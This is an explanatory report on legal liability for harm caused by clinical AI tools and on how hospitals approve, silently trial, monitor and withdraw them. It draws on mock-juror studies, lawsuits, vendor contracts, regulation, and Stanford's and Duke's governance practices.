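Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law does not necessarily discourage doctors from following AI. That conclusion is reasonable, but the results are less reassuring for doctors who want to override the AI. The experiments also included only overrides that ended badly. In practice, a correct override usually prevents harm and so never reaches a jury.

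The evidence comes from one scenario about one cancer drug. Only 248 German doctors remained after exclusions, all from academic hospitals. Participants gave questionnaire ratings rather than verdicts, and none heard expert witnesses or deliberated with other jurors. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, though lawyers settle with a likely verdict in mind.

Radiologists face a more specific danger, because the AI's result may remain in the record after they miss an abnormality. For a 2025 study in NEJM AI, Bernstein and colleagues presented more than 1,300 people with hypothetical lawsuits over such a miss, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one case, the radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, the radiologist missed lung cancer and the patient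 died.

Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that when the AI had found the abnormality the radiologist missed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Both figures were higher than when the AI had missed it too. Bernstein said a radiologist who misses something the AI finds could be worse off than one who had no AI.

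Fewer participants blamed the radiologist when they learned how often the AI was wrong. Knowing the error rate could matter even more in cases involving sepsis alerts. A juror who hears only that the software warned a nurse may assume that she ignored a clear danger. If her lawyer can show that 88 of every 100 alerts were false, as in the 2021 Michigan test, dismissing one looks less reckless. But her lawyer can use such a figure only if the hospital has measured the tool's accuracy, and it would not excuse her if she never looked at the patient.

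In the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Bernstein's group then tested whether the radiologist's way of working made a difference. The 282 participants read about a patient with a suspected stroke whose radiologist missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. A clot-dissolving drug then made the bleed worse. Participants sided with the patient less often if the radiologist had read the scan twice instead of once, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). The patient's injury was the same either way, so participants seem to have given the radiologist credit for taking care. However, a second reading takes time, and hospitals often buy this software to save time.

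### Lawsuits so far

A few cases have begun to test who is responsible. In Alabama, a family brought a wrongful death claim involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The software developer was not held liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors, according to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). Other developers can easily add the same term to their licences.

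Two patients in the United States have sued over TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside the nose and sinuses. Its maker, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that it had added AI to identify anatomy and suggest a path. Erin Ralph, who had surgery in 2022, alleges that the system gave her surgeon inaccurate information about where the instruments were. She and Donna Fernihough, who had surgery in 2023, both say that an injured carotid artery led to a stroke.

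Acclarent denies the claims, and its owner, Integra LifeSciences, says no evidence links the AI to the injuries. The cause could also be the instrument tracking, the way staff set up the system, or the surgery itself. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟* reports that a Texas appeals court rejected Acclarent's petition in a dispute over redacted documents on September 21, 2026. The ruling did not decide who was at fault, but such documents may show how a company tested its system and what it knew about the risks. Without them, a jury would have much better evidence about what the surgeon did than about how the software worked.

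A Brazilian case raises the problem of software that clinicians cannot overrule. Rebeca Molina, a 32-year-old psychologist, died after waiting five days to be moved to intensive care. Her family is suing and alleges that the state's bed-allocation system repeatedly ranked her too low, even though her doctors pressed for a transfer. The state health department says transfers depend on finding a vacancy, according to IBTimes UK's *Brazilian Woman Dies After AI Flags Her as Too Low a Priority*. If the family is right, it would make little sense to hold her doctors responsible for the ranking.

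### Do clinicians take the blame for the system?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the nearest human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even if that person had little control over it. The term compares the operator, who shields the system from blame, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Tom Lawton, a British intensive care doctor, and his colleagues have similarly warned that clinicians could become "liability sinks" for AI.

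The argument fits much of how hospitals use these tools. The developer and the hospital make most of the choices before an alert appears, and the clinician controls only the last step, often with a few minutes to decide. But the clinician is the person the patient met and whose name is in the record. Johns Hopkins researchers quoted by Bettelheim found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

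Many clinicians accept responsibility for harm to patients when they use AI. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* said that if a doctor trusted a machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be the doctor's fault. A speaker on an AMA panel said that physicians who use AI "are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", according to Medical Economics.

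There are good reasons to hold clinicians responsible when they use an AI tool. Only the clinician can examine the patient, and a doctor who knew that someone else would be held responsible for her mistakes might check less carefully. Patients also need someone who can explain what happened and why. Doctors already rely on laboratory machines and other tools they did not build, and they remain responsible for treatment.

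The comparison with laboratory machines also shows the limits of the doctor's responsibility. If a badly calibrated machine gives a wrong potassium result, few people would blame a doctor for acting on it unless the result made no sense for that patient and she ignored this. Negligence law works roughly this way, since it requires reasonable care, not a perfect outcome. But jurors and hospitals may mistake the doctor's final say for proof that she could have caught the error.

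Experiments give reason to doubt that a clinician could have caught the AI's error. When 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages, most of them missed the error in any one faulty draft, and explanations did little to protect hospital clinicians from a biased model. If most competent doctors would miss an error, it is hard to say that missing it falls below the standard of care. A clinician should answer for ignoring what she could reasonably have noticed in the time she had. The hospital is better placed to answer for a protocol with no exceptions or a ward with too few nurses, and the developer for known faults that it did not disclose.

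The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license American doctors, advised in 2024 that doctors who choose to use AI are responsible for how they respond to its recommendations. They should be ready to explain why they followed a recommendation, and should document why they departed from one. This is sensible for a diagnosis they have time to consider, but documenting every departure is a heavy burden when a tool sends dozens of false alerts. The guidance also addresses doctors who choose to use AI, and many clinicians have no choice about using it.

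### A nurse following a protocol

Nurses are in a different legal position from doctors because they often act on someone else's instructions. Following a protocol helps a nurse's defense, because the protocol is good evidence of what the hospital and its doctors consider standard care, but it does not protect the nurse completely. The law generally expects competent nurses to notice an obvious danger to a patient, raise it with someone who can change the order, and keep raising it if nobody listens.

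If Hart had given the fluids and the woman had died with fluid in her lungs, he would have found it hard to defend his silence, because he had seen the dialysis catheter and understood the risk. A colleague who had not seen the catheter, and had no reason to look for it, would have had a better defence. In either case the hospital would probably have had to pay, since hospitals are generally liable for their employees' actions. The family could also have sued the hospital over a protocol that made no exception for kidney failure.

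They would still have to prove that the fluids killed her. In the reanalysis of the CLOVERS trial, 46.7% of dialysis patients assigned to more fluid died before going home, compared with 20.5% of those assigned to less. If the extra fluid caused the whole difference, the share of deaths in the first group that it caused was:

(46.7 − 20.5) / 46.7 = 56%

That is just above the 50% the family needs, and it comes from a small subgroup of the trial. If the true death rates were 35% and 20%, the share would be 43%, and the family would need other evidence.

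If Hart had withheld the fluids and gone back to his other patients, and the woman had died of untreated sepsis, he would have been in serious trouble. Instead, the argument brought in a physician, who took over the decision. Having a physician take over is a nurse's best legal protection. A nurse who calls three times and gets no answer has a good case that the hospital was negligent.

None of the mock-juror experiments described here involved a nurse. Jurors might be more forgiving of someone who was following orders, or might think a nurse had even less right than a doctor to disagree with the computer.

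### What the contracts say

Hospitals and vendors often agree in advance, by contract, who will pay if a patient is harmed. The main tool is an indemnification clause, in which one side promises to cover the other's losses. Suppose a jury awards a patient $2 million and finds the hospital and the vendor equally responsible. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the vendor, it may have to pay the vendor's $1 million as well as its own. The patient can normally still sue the vendor, because she did not sign the contract.

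Vendors also use disclaimers saying that the tool only supports judgment and that the clinician must check every output. An opinion article on KevinMD (2026), a website for doctors' commentary, argues that such terms put the clinician's licence at risk for the model's mistakes. It advises vendors to offer clear performance claims, a defined use and real indemnification. The Alabama case shows that such terms can affect a patient's claim even if the patient never agreed to them.

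Some vendors accept more of the risk. Digital Diagnostics, whose software detects diabetic eye disease, carries malpractice insurance and assumes liability for injuries the system causes. This commitment is better evidence of the software's accuracy than a sales brochure, because it would be expensive for a company that expected many errors.

### California and the European Union

California law bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences. The rule covers both vendors and hospitals, but the patient still has to prove her case. Vendors and hospitals can also still blame the clinician for not overriding the tool, an argument that the vetoed AB 2575 would have restricted.

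The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A patient injured by a defective product has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient's claim is likely to be right, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link.

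This removes the main obstacle American patients face when they sue a developer and reduces the advantage a company gets from an opaque model. But a wrong output does not by itself make a tool defective. A sepsis model that misses 40% of cases may be as safe as people are entitled to expect, particularly if the company disclosed its limits. A hospital that substantially changes the software outside the manufacturer's control could also count as a manufacturer. Each country's own law still governs claims that a doctor or hospital was careless. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in AI cases.

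### Proposals to move the liability

The American Medical Association (AMA) wants doctors to bear less of the risk. In autumn 2026, it published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems and criticizes vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). In November, it called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Under the policy, a hospital, insurer or vendor that required a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors. AI companies would have to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance.

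The AMA represents the doctors who would benefit from its proposal, but its point about required tools is strong, because a doctor who must use a product cannot protect herself by choosing a better one. The weak part of the proposal is the condition that the tool be used "as intended". Vendors intend clinicians to check every output, so a doctor who signed a wrong note after a quick look might have no protection. If the law instead protected anyone who used the tool for its normal purpose, clinicians would have less reason to check its outputs.

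Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how the systems perform, because flaws in an opaque model are hard to identify. Device makers, however, oppose new monitoring duties that ignore a product's risk.

Another option is to make the hospital pay for all injuries caused by the tools it uses, and let it recover money from the vendor afterwards. This would suit sepsis alerts, because the hospital chooses the threshold, the protocol and the staffing. The patient would not have to work out whether the clinician, the hospital or the vendor made the mistake, and the hospital would have a strong reason to test its tools.

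Shifting liability from doctors to hospitals could also make hospitals too cautious about adopting AI tools. Suppose doctors, hospitals and developers each bear a third of the cost of injuries, and a new rule moves the doctors' third to the hospital. The hospital's share doubles, so an AI tool has to cut injuries by more than half before the hospital pays less than it did before the rule. If a tool cut injuries by 40%, the hospital would still pay 20% more, and it might reject the tool even though patients would benefit. Hospitals that employ their doctors already pay for most of the doctors' mistakes, so the change would affect them less.

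Under shared liability, a court divides the cost according to each party's fault, so the hospital doesn't have to pay for everything. But the patient then has to prove what each party did wrong, which means hiring experts to examine a model that its own users don't understand. For a small injury, the experts could easily cost more than the claim is worth.

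## How hospitals approve, monitor and withdraw AI tools

No single body approves AI tools for American hospitals the way the FDA approves new drugs, and hospitals often have to test the tools themselves, as Scientific American points out. A few large academic hospitals, including Stanford's and Duke's, have published detailed accounts of how they do this. Most other hospitals that use predictive AI say they test at least some of it. There are few published cases of a hospital withdrawing a tool after adopting it.

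### From request to withdrawal

A careful hospital might divide the decisions like this:

| Stage | Who decides | Evidence needed | What would stop the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Head of the department that wants it | A real problem, and a plan for what staff will do with the output | Nobody can say what staff would do differently |
| Inventory entry | Committee's staff | Owner, version, users and alert threshold | Nobody agrees to own it |
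| Risk rating | AI committee | How much harm a wrong output could do, and how soon staff must act | Too dangerous for the supervision available |
| Vendor evidence | AI committee and data scientists | Independent tests on similar patients | Vendor will not share its results |
| Local validation | Data scientists | Accuracy on the hospital's past records, by patient group | Too many missed cases or false alerts |
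| Silent trial | Data scientists and a clinical lead | Accuracy and number of alerts on live data | Missing data, or more alerts than staff can answer |
| Limited launch | AI committee | Staff responses and patient outcomes on a few wards | Harm, or no benefit |
| Monitoring | The tool's owner | Regular figures compared with limits set in advance | A figure passes its limit |
| Withdrawal | AI committee, or the owner in an emergency | A fault, and a safe way to work without the tool | A fault that nobody can fix |

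At Stanford Health Care, every AI system proposed for deployment must go through a review called FURM, short for "fair, useful and reliable AI models". *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes its three stages, which cover whether the tool is worth having, how to install it and how to measure its effects. A clinician, researcher or vendor usually makes the request. Specialists in medicine, data science, IT, finance and ethics then assess parts of it, and a committee of hospital and medical school leaders meets monthly to decide which tools advance.

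The first stage includes a computer simulation that combines the model's accuracy with the number of patients staff have time to see. Suppose a model correctly flags 20 patients a day, but the response team can visit only 12. The other eight gain nothing from the alert, and a more accurate model would not help them. A committee that looked only at the AUROC would miss this limit on staff time.

A hospital needs an inventory of its AI tools because it can't monitor a tool it doesn't know it has, and many tools arrive with the health record system. NYU Langone Health used to list its alerts and other decision support in a spreadsheet and review them only when someone had a reason to. According to *Giving Your Electronic Health Record a Checkup After COVID-19*, NYU Langone moved the list to a database that can send each alert's owner a message showing how often the alert fires. The owner has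 to record a review, and a committee can see who has done so.

Rating tools by risk saves effort because less dangerous tools get a shorter review. When Stanford's team assessed GPT-4 for drafting replies to patients' messages, it looked only at the ethical questions, so that a pilot could begin. Callahan and colleagues say an estimate of usefulness was not needed. That is debatable, since later studies found that clinicians left most such drafts unused and often missed the errors in them.

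A committee reviewing the vendor's evidence needs to know whether the results apply to its own patients. Benjamin Laughton, who leads nursing informatics at Cook County Health in Chicago, says in Becker's Hospital Review's *Why AI-savvy is nursing's new edge* that his team asks how the model performs in their patient population, whether anyone has validated it, and whether it reduces clicks and duplicate documentation. A vendor can often answer the first question only if the hospital helps it run a test.

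### Silent trials

Testing a tool on past records can overstate how well it will perform in use, because researchers have often cleaned the records and removed incomplete cases. In a silent trial, the hospital runs the tool on live data but hides the outputs from clinicians. The tool can't influence care, so staff responses to it don't distort its accuracy figures.

*The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. Its published AUROC was 0.90, but in the silent trial it was 0.50, so doctors would have received predictions no better than guessing if the hospital had launched it straight away. The researchers found that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was blocked, and that the format of the scans had changed. After they corrected these problems, the AUROC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial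 data.

*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* reports that Duke ran its sepsis tool, Sepsis Watch, silently for three months before launch to decide how many alerts its staff could handle. Staff agreed that one rapid-response nurse could handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour, and the team considered both that limit and the positive predictive value when setting the thresholds. Clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases after a 72-hour delay, when they could see more of what had happened to the patients. The tool rated about seven patients as high risk on an average day.

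A silent trial raises an ethical problem if the hidden output shows that a patient is in danger. Duke told the clinical leaders who could see the results to contact the ward if a patient needed immediate action. This slightly distorts the trial's measurements, but few people would accept leaving the ward uninformed.

Duke later made silent evaluation one of four phases in ABCDS, its oversight programme for clinical algorithms, according to *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* reports that the programme covered 52 models when its designers described it. A review described in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) found huge variation in how researchers run silent trials and what they measure. A committee that hears a tool has passed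 a silent trial should therefore ask how long it ran, on which patients, and what result would have counted as failure.

A silent trial also can't show whether nurses will respond to the alerts or patients will benefit, so a limited launch comes next. Stanford calls this a "loud" deployment and may choose at random which patients or units get the tool first. Random assignment adds little work when a hospital can't train every ward at once, and it gives much better evidence than comparing this year's patients with last year's.

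### A sepsis tool that did not advance

Callahan and colleagues published the results of Stanford's first six reviews. Two tools had moved into implementation by then.

| Tool | Patients affected a year | Could pay for itself? | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for narrowed leg arteries | About 1,400 | Yes | Yes |
| Measuring calcium in heart arteries from CT scans | About 5,800 | Yes | No |
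| Preventing emergency visits by cancer patients | About 700 | No | No |
| Screening for a severe type of heart attack | About 150 | No | No |
| Improving inpatient documentation and billing codes | About 35,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Identifying sepsis acquired in hospital | About 2,700 | No | No |

The review of the sepsis tool found that nobody had tested the model in a clinical setting, and that it was unclear what "safety testing" would mean for it. The financial projection was also poor, because the cases the model missed would cost a lot, for example through longer hospital stays, compared with the benefit of the cases it caught. Stanford would have needed outside money to run the tool.

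The financial argument is a less convincing reason to hold back a tool than the lack of testing. The cost of a missed case should count against the tool only if staff would have caught the case without it, as can happen when they relax because no alert has appeared. But a hospital has good reason to hold back a sepsis model that nobody has tried on a ward, because the first version of Epic's sepsis model performed so badly.

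Stanford's leaders decided against recommending the heart attack tool because it would affect so few people. Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate that integrating one AI model into a hospital's work costs more than $200,000. For 150 patients, that is more than $1,300 each in the first year, compared with about $6 each for the documentation tool. Cost per patient is a poor measure of value by itself, because a heart attack is much more serious than a badly coded chart. The reviewers also noted that the documentation tool could increase patients' bills.

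Stanford does not require every tool to pay for itself. Christopher Sharp, its chief medical information officer, said in Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026) that Stanford uses AI scribes because they improve how doctors see patients, not because they increase the number of patients seen. Still, a committee that has to balance a budget will find it easier to approve a tool that raises revenue than one that prevents a rare disaster.

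### What to monitor

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Stanford monitors its AI tools after launch. Stanford checks whether the software is running properly, whether its outputs are still accurate, and whether it still benefits patients or clinicians. Each tool's plan specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act if the measurement changes, and what that person should do.

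For an alert, five measures cover most of what a hospital needs to know.

| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | How often an alert is right | It can fall because treatment is working |
| Alerts per nurse per shift | How much work the tool creates | An average can hide one overloaded nurse |
| Response and override rates | Whether staff act on the alerts, and where they disagree | Staff may respond only because policy requires it |
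| Results by patient group | Whether the tool does worse for some patients | Small groups give unreliable figures |
| Patient outcomes | Whether patients do better | Outcomes also change for other reasons |

The right number of alerts depends on who receives them. Duke's limit of four an hour would allow 48 in a twelve-hour shift, which might suit a nurse whose job is to respond to them but would overwhelm one with five patients to look after.

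*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) recommends that hospitals also watch for clusters of overrides, IT complaints and near-miss reports. It advises regular reviews, with extra ones after an incident, a sudden change in performance or a software update. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement reports that some hospitals make three people jointly responsible for each tool: a clinician who understands the patients, a data scientist who interprets the figures, and an IT specialist who keeps the software running.

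### Why accuracy changes

A model learns from past patients, and it becomes less accurate if new patients or their records differ in ways that matter, a problem researchers call drift. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists causes including new diseases, different patients, and changes in equipment or treatment. Even if the laboratory only renames a blood test, the model may stop receiving the results and treat every patient as if nobody had ordered the test.

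When COVID-19 arrived, sepsis alerts jumped across the 24 hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied, and they were still elevated five weeks after the first case. A committee could have seen that change within days, because counting alerts does not require establishing who had sepsis. Changes in positive predictive value take longer to detect, since reviewers have to wait for diagnoses.

A tool can also appear to get worse because clinicians act on its alerts and prevent the events it predicts. Suppose a hospital tests a model that predicts which patients will deteriorate. In a silent trial of 1,000 patients, the model flags 135, of whom 40 deteriorate. The hospital then turns on the alerts, and prompt treatment prevents half of such cases. The second column below shows the result, and the third shows what might happen if the alerts prevented nothing and the model had become worse at choosing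 whom to flag.

| | Silent trial | Alerts prevent half the flagged cases | Alerts prevent nothing and the model has drifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 135 | 135 | 135 |
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| All patients who deteriorate | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% | 40% |

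The positive predictive value halves in both cases, so a committee that looked only at this figure might withdraw a tool that was preventing deterioration in 20 patients. The total number of patients who deteriorate distinguishes the two cases here, but on a real ward that number also changes with staffing, the season and the mix of patients. The hospital therefore needs a comparison group, such as wards that have not yet received the tool.

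Retraining the model on the new data can make matters worse. The records now include 20 patients who had warning signs but did well because staff treated them. The warning signs therefore look harmless in the data, and a model trained on those records may give similar patients lower scores. Staff would then stop treating them early, and they would deteriorate again. Developers can reduce this problem by training on data from before the launch or by accounting for treatment, though older data become less useful as care changes.

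### How many hospitals test their tools

Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota led one of the first national studies of whether hospitals test predictive models on their own patients. The study used 2023 survey answers from 2,425 hospitals, about 65% of which used such models. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports that 61% of those using models had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. These figures seem to count only hospitals that tested most or all of their models, because about 80% of hospitals using models in the same survey had tested at least some for accuracy.

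Hospitals reported more testing in the American Hospital Association's 2024 survey. These are the answers from hospitals that used predictive AI:

| Type of check, 2024 | All or most models | Some or few models | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% |

Very few hospitals said they did no testing. Many more answered that they didn't know, even though the person answering was supposed to be the one who knew most about the hospital's health IT, usually the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether anyone has tested a sepsis model for bias, a nurse on the ward is unlikely to find out.

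The survey also doesn't measure how good the testing was. Two hospitals could both answer yes even if one ran a three-month silent trial and the other compared a few alerts with patients' charts. Stanford HAI's 2026 policy brief *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* states that most radiology AI in use lacks robust performance monitoring. Although radiology AI is a different kind of tool, this is a reason to interpret the 58% and 20% in the last row cautiously.

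More hospitals now need to do this work, because use of AI that writes text has grown quickly. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the 2024 rate. A third used AI to summarise charts for nursing handoffs. Hospitals with at least one of the survey's 16 uses of AI had 9.4 on average. The paper gives the share of hospitals using predictive AI as 66% in its text and 69% in a table, both below the 71% reported for 2024. This is probably not a real decline, because the new analysis counts hospitals that answered "don't know" as non-users and the earlier one left them out.

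Hospitals were more likely to evaluate AI tools locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger system or built their own models, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Nong's team suggested that other hospitals may skip local evaluation because of the cost, a lack of technical staff or a belief that nobody requires it. Small rural hospitals often buy finished products, which the developers may have designed for very different patients.

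After adjusting for other characteristics, Richwine and colleagues found that critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote, were about 8 percentage points less likely than other hospitals to use predictive AI. They were no less likely to use generative AI, the newest kind, even though some of them are among the hospitals with the fewest people to check it.

Small hospitals also have too few patients to measure accuracy well. Suppose a hospital has 30 sepsis cases a year and its tool catches 18 of them, or 60%. The tool's true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. A large hospital system with 1,000 cases could narrow that range to between 57% and 63%. Pooling results with similar hospitals would help the small hospital, but hiring a data scientist would not solve the problem.

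### Which rules are binding

Several sets of rules and guidance now cover this work, but only some of them bind hospitals.

| Rule or guidance | Whom it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance | American health care organisations | Voluntary |
| Section 1557 rule on decision support tools | Providers that receive federal health funding | In effect since May 2025 |
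| California's SB 503 | Developers and health care providers | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems | Developers and users in the European Union | Law, but most duties delayed until December 2027 or August 2028 |

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued its AI guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, in September 2025. The two organisations ask hospitals to set up a governance structure, tell patients about AI where appropriate, protect their data, check tools for bias, monitor quality, train staff and report safety problems confidentially. They planned to follow the guidance with practical playbooks and a voluntary certification. Hospitals can ignore the guidance without losing their accreditation, but it could become influential if courts or insurers start to treat it as normal practice.

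The federal rule comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision support tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools. The rule covers paper scoring charts as well as AI. It does not set a minimum accuracy or require a silent trial.

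A hospital that only checks for inputs such as race can miss a biased tool. Ziad Obermeyer, a Berkeley professor, studied an algorithm that predicted patients' future costs without using race at all. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed. The federal rule also bans discrimination through these tools more generally, but a hospital would find this kind of bias only by comparing results between groups.

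California's SB 503 comes closer to requiring that comparison. According to Holland & Knight, developers and health care providers must make reasonable efforts to identify clinical decision support systems with a foreseeable risk of giving some groups worse access, care or outcomes, and take reasonable steps to reduce that risk. Developers must give hospitals documents on the training data, performance, bias tests and recommended monitoring. Hospitals must monitor the systems' effects and address the problems they find. A small hospital could therefore begin with the developer's tests but would still have to monitor the effects on its own patients.

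The EU AI Act sets the most detailed duties of human oversight. Its high-risk category includes emergency triage systems and AI in many medical devices. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, watch for automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system. Hospitals must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. A hospital that has reason to think a system is dangerous must suspend its use and tell the developer.

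Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026 and August 2027. The EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses the law lists separately, such as emergency triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The requirement for authority could help nurses in much the same way as California's AB 1979, which protects their independent judgment.

### Do committees change what happens on the ward?

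Bedside nurses seldom seem to have a vote on which AI tools a hospital adopts. At Stanford, the executive committee that decides which tools advance is made up of hospital and medical school leaders. Clinicians can request a tool or give interviews for its ethical review, but only as advisers. Brad Goettl of the American Nurses Enterprise told Hagland he was concerned that developers build clinical tools without nurses' input and that nurses do not govern them. He said a hospital redesigning its emergency department needs both a triage nurse and a nurse who specialises in information technology, because neither knows the other's work well enough.

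Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, staffed his team with doctors and no nurses until the chief nursing officer objected. He now advises hospitals to ask nurses first and to believe the nurse when a nurse and a doctor disagree. His change of mind is encouraging, but it depended on a senior nurse with enough influence to object. Union contracts can give bedside staff a more dependable role. At Mission Hospital in North Carolina, for example, the union says the hospital needs its approval to use AI.

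A vote also gives nurses less influence if the committee meets after the hospital has signed the contract. A nurse who sees the silent trial's results can point out that 20 alerts a shift is too many, or that most arrive during the medication round. The hospital can still change the alert threshold at that stage without admitting that it bought the wrong product.

Staff reports sometimes lead to repairs. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital that used override records to find malfunctioning alerts. An expert panel reviewed the most common ones and chose to fix an alert about mismatches between patients' infections and their isolation precautions. The project used the hospital's existing software and took a few months. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes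 a similar process for a newer kind of tool. Engineers fix the problems that monitoring finds, then test whether the fixes worked.

Neither example shows that the nurse or doctor who noticed the fault heard what happened after it was reported. People stop reporting faults when their reports seem to lead to nothing. A hospital could check whether staff hear back by choosing ten past reports at random and asking the people who made them what the outcome was.

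Withdrawal is harder to document. UC Davis Health dropped the BioButton after a pilot, and Michigan's hospital paused its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, but ending a pilot or temporarily pausing a tool is easier than removing an established one. Sharp said that Stanford needs to identify unsuccessful uses of AI quickly and end them, though he did not name any it had ended. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on AI after its launch, found repeated calls for ways to retire models but little direct evidence of how organisations do it.

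Even strong evidence against a tool may not force a decision. *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* points out that publishing the 2021 Michigan test set no deadline for Epic or its customers to respond. Four years later, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis model. Some may have tested it locally and found that it worked well enough, while others may have had nobody responsible for checking.

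A committee can make it easier to withdraw an AI tool by agreeing before launch on the conditions for stopping its use. It might decide, for example, to suspend an alert if its positive predictive value falls below 10% for two months and a comparison with other wards shows no benefit. The tool's supporters would then have to justify an exception, so its critics would not have to argue for removal. The hospital also needs a plan for working without the tool, because nurses who have relied on an alert may have to start screening patients by hand again.

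### Cost and delay

Careful review is slow. When Callahan and colleagues described Stanford's review process, the team could complete one stage of one assessment a month and aimed to bring three to five tools into use each year. At that rate, a hospital starting with none would need two to three years to reach the average of nine uses that Richwine and colleagues found. Stanford has its own data scientists and ethicists, but the Institute for Healthcare Improvement warns that most health systems do not yet have the staff or money to monitor AI comprehensively.

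Delaying a tool that works can lead to preventable deaths. If a deterioration alert would prevent 12 deaths a year, a three-month silent trial would mean three deaths that the alert would have prevented. But the hospital doesn't know in advance that the alert works. If the alert's data feed were faulty, as with the kidney model's scans, launching at once might prevent no deaths and send nurses to the wrong patients. The case for a silent trial is therefore strongest when there is little outside evidence for the tool. If the tool has already reduced deaths in a randomised trial, a hospital might reasonably run a shorter silent trial, mainly to check the data and count the alerts.

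Hospitals can avoid some of the delay. Duke's clinical leaders used the silent period to test how staff would work with Sepsis Watch, and a hospital can also use those months to write its protocol and train nurses. A low-risk tool, such as one that predicts missed appointments, can skip most of the stages if staff can easily correct its mistakes.

A small hospital can't copy Stanford, but it can afford some of the most useful checks. It can ask its record vendor to run a sepsis alert silently for a month, count how many alerts each nurse would have received, and have a doctor and a nurse read 50 of the flagged charts together. If only three of those patients had sepsis, the hospital can raise the threshold or reject the tool before ward staff have to respond to any alerts.
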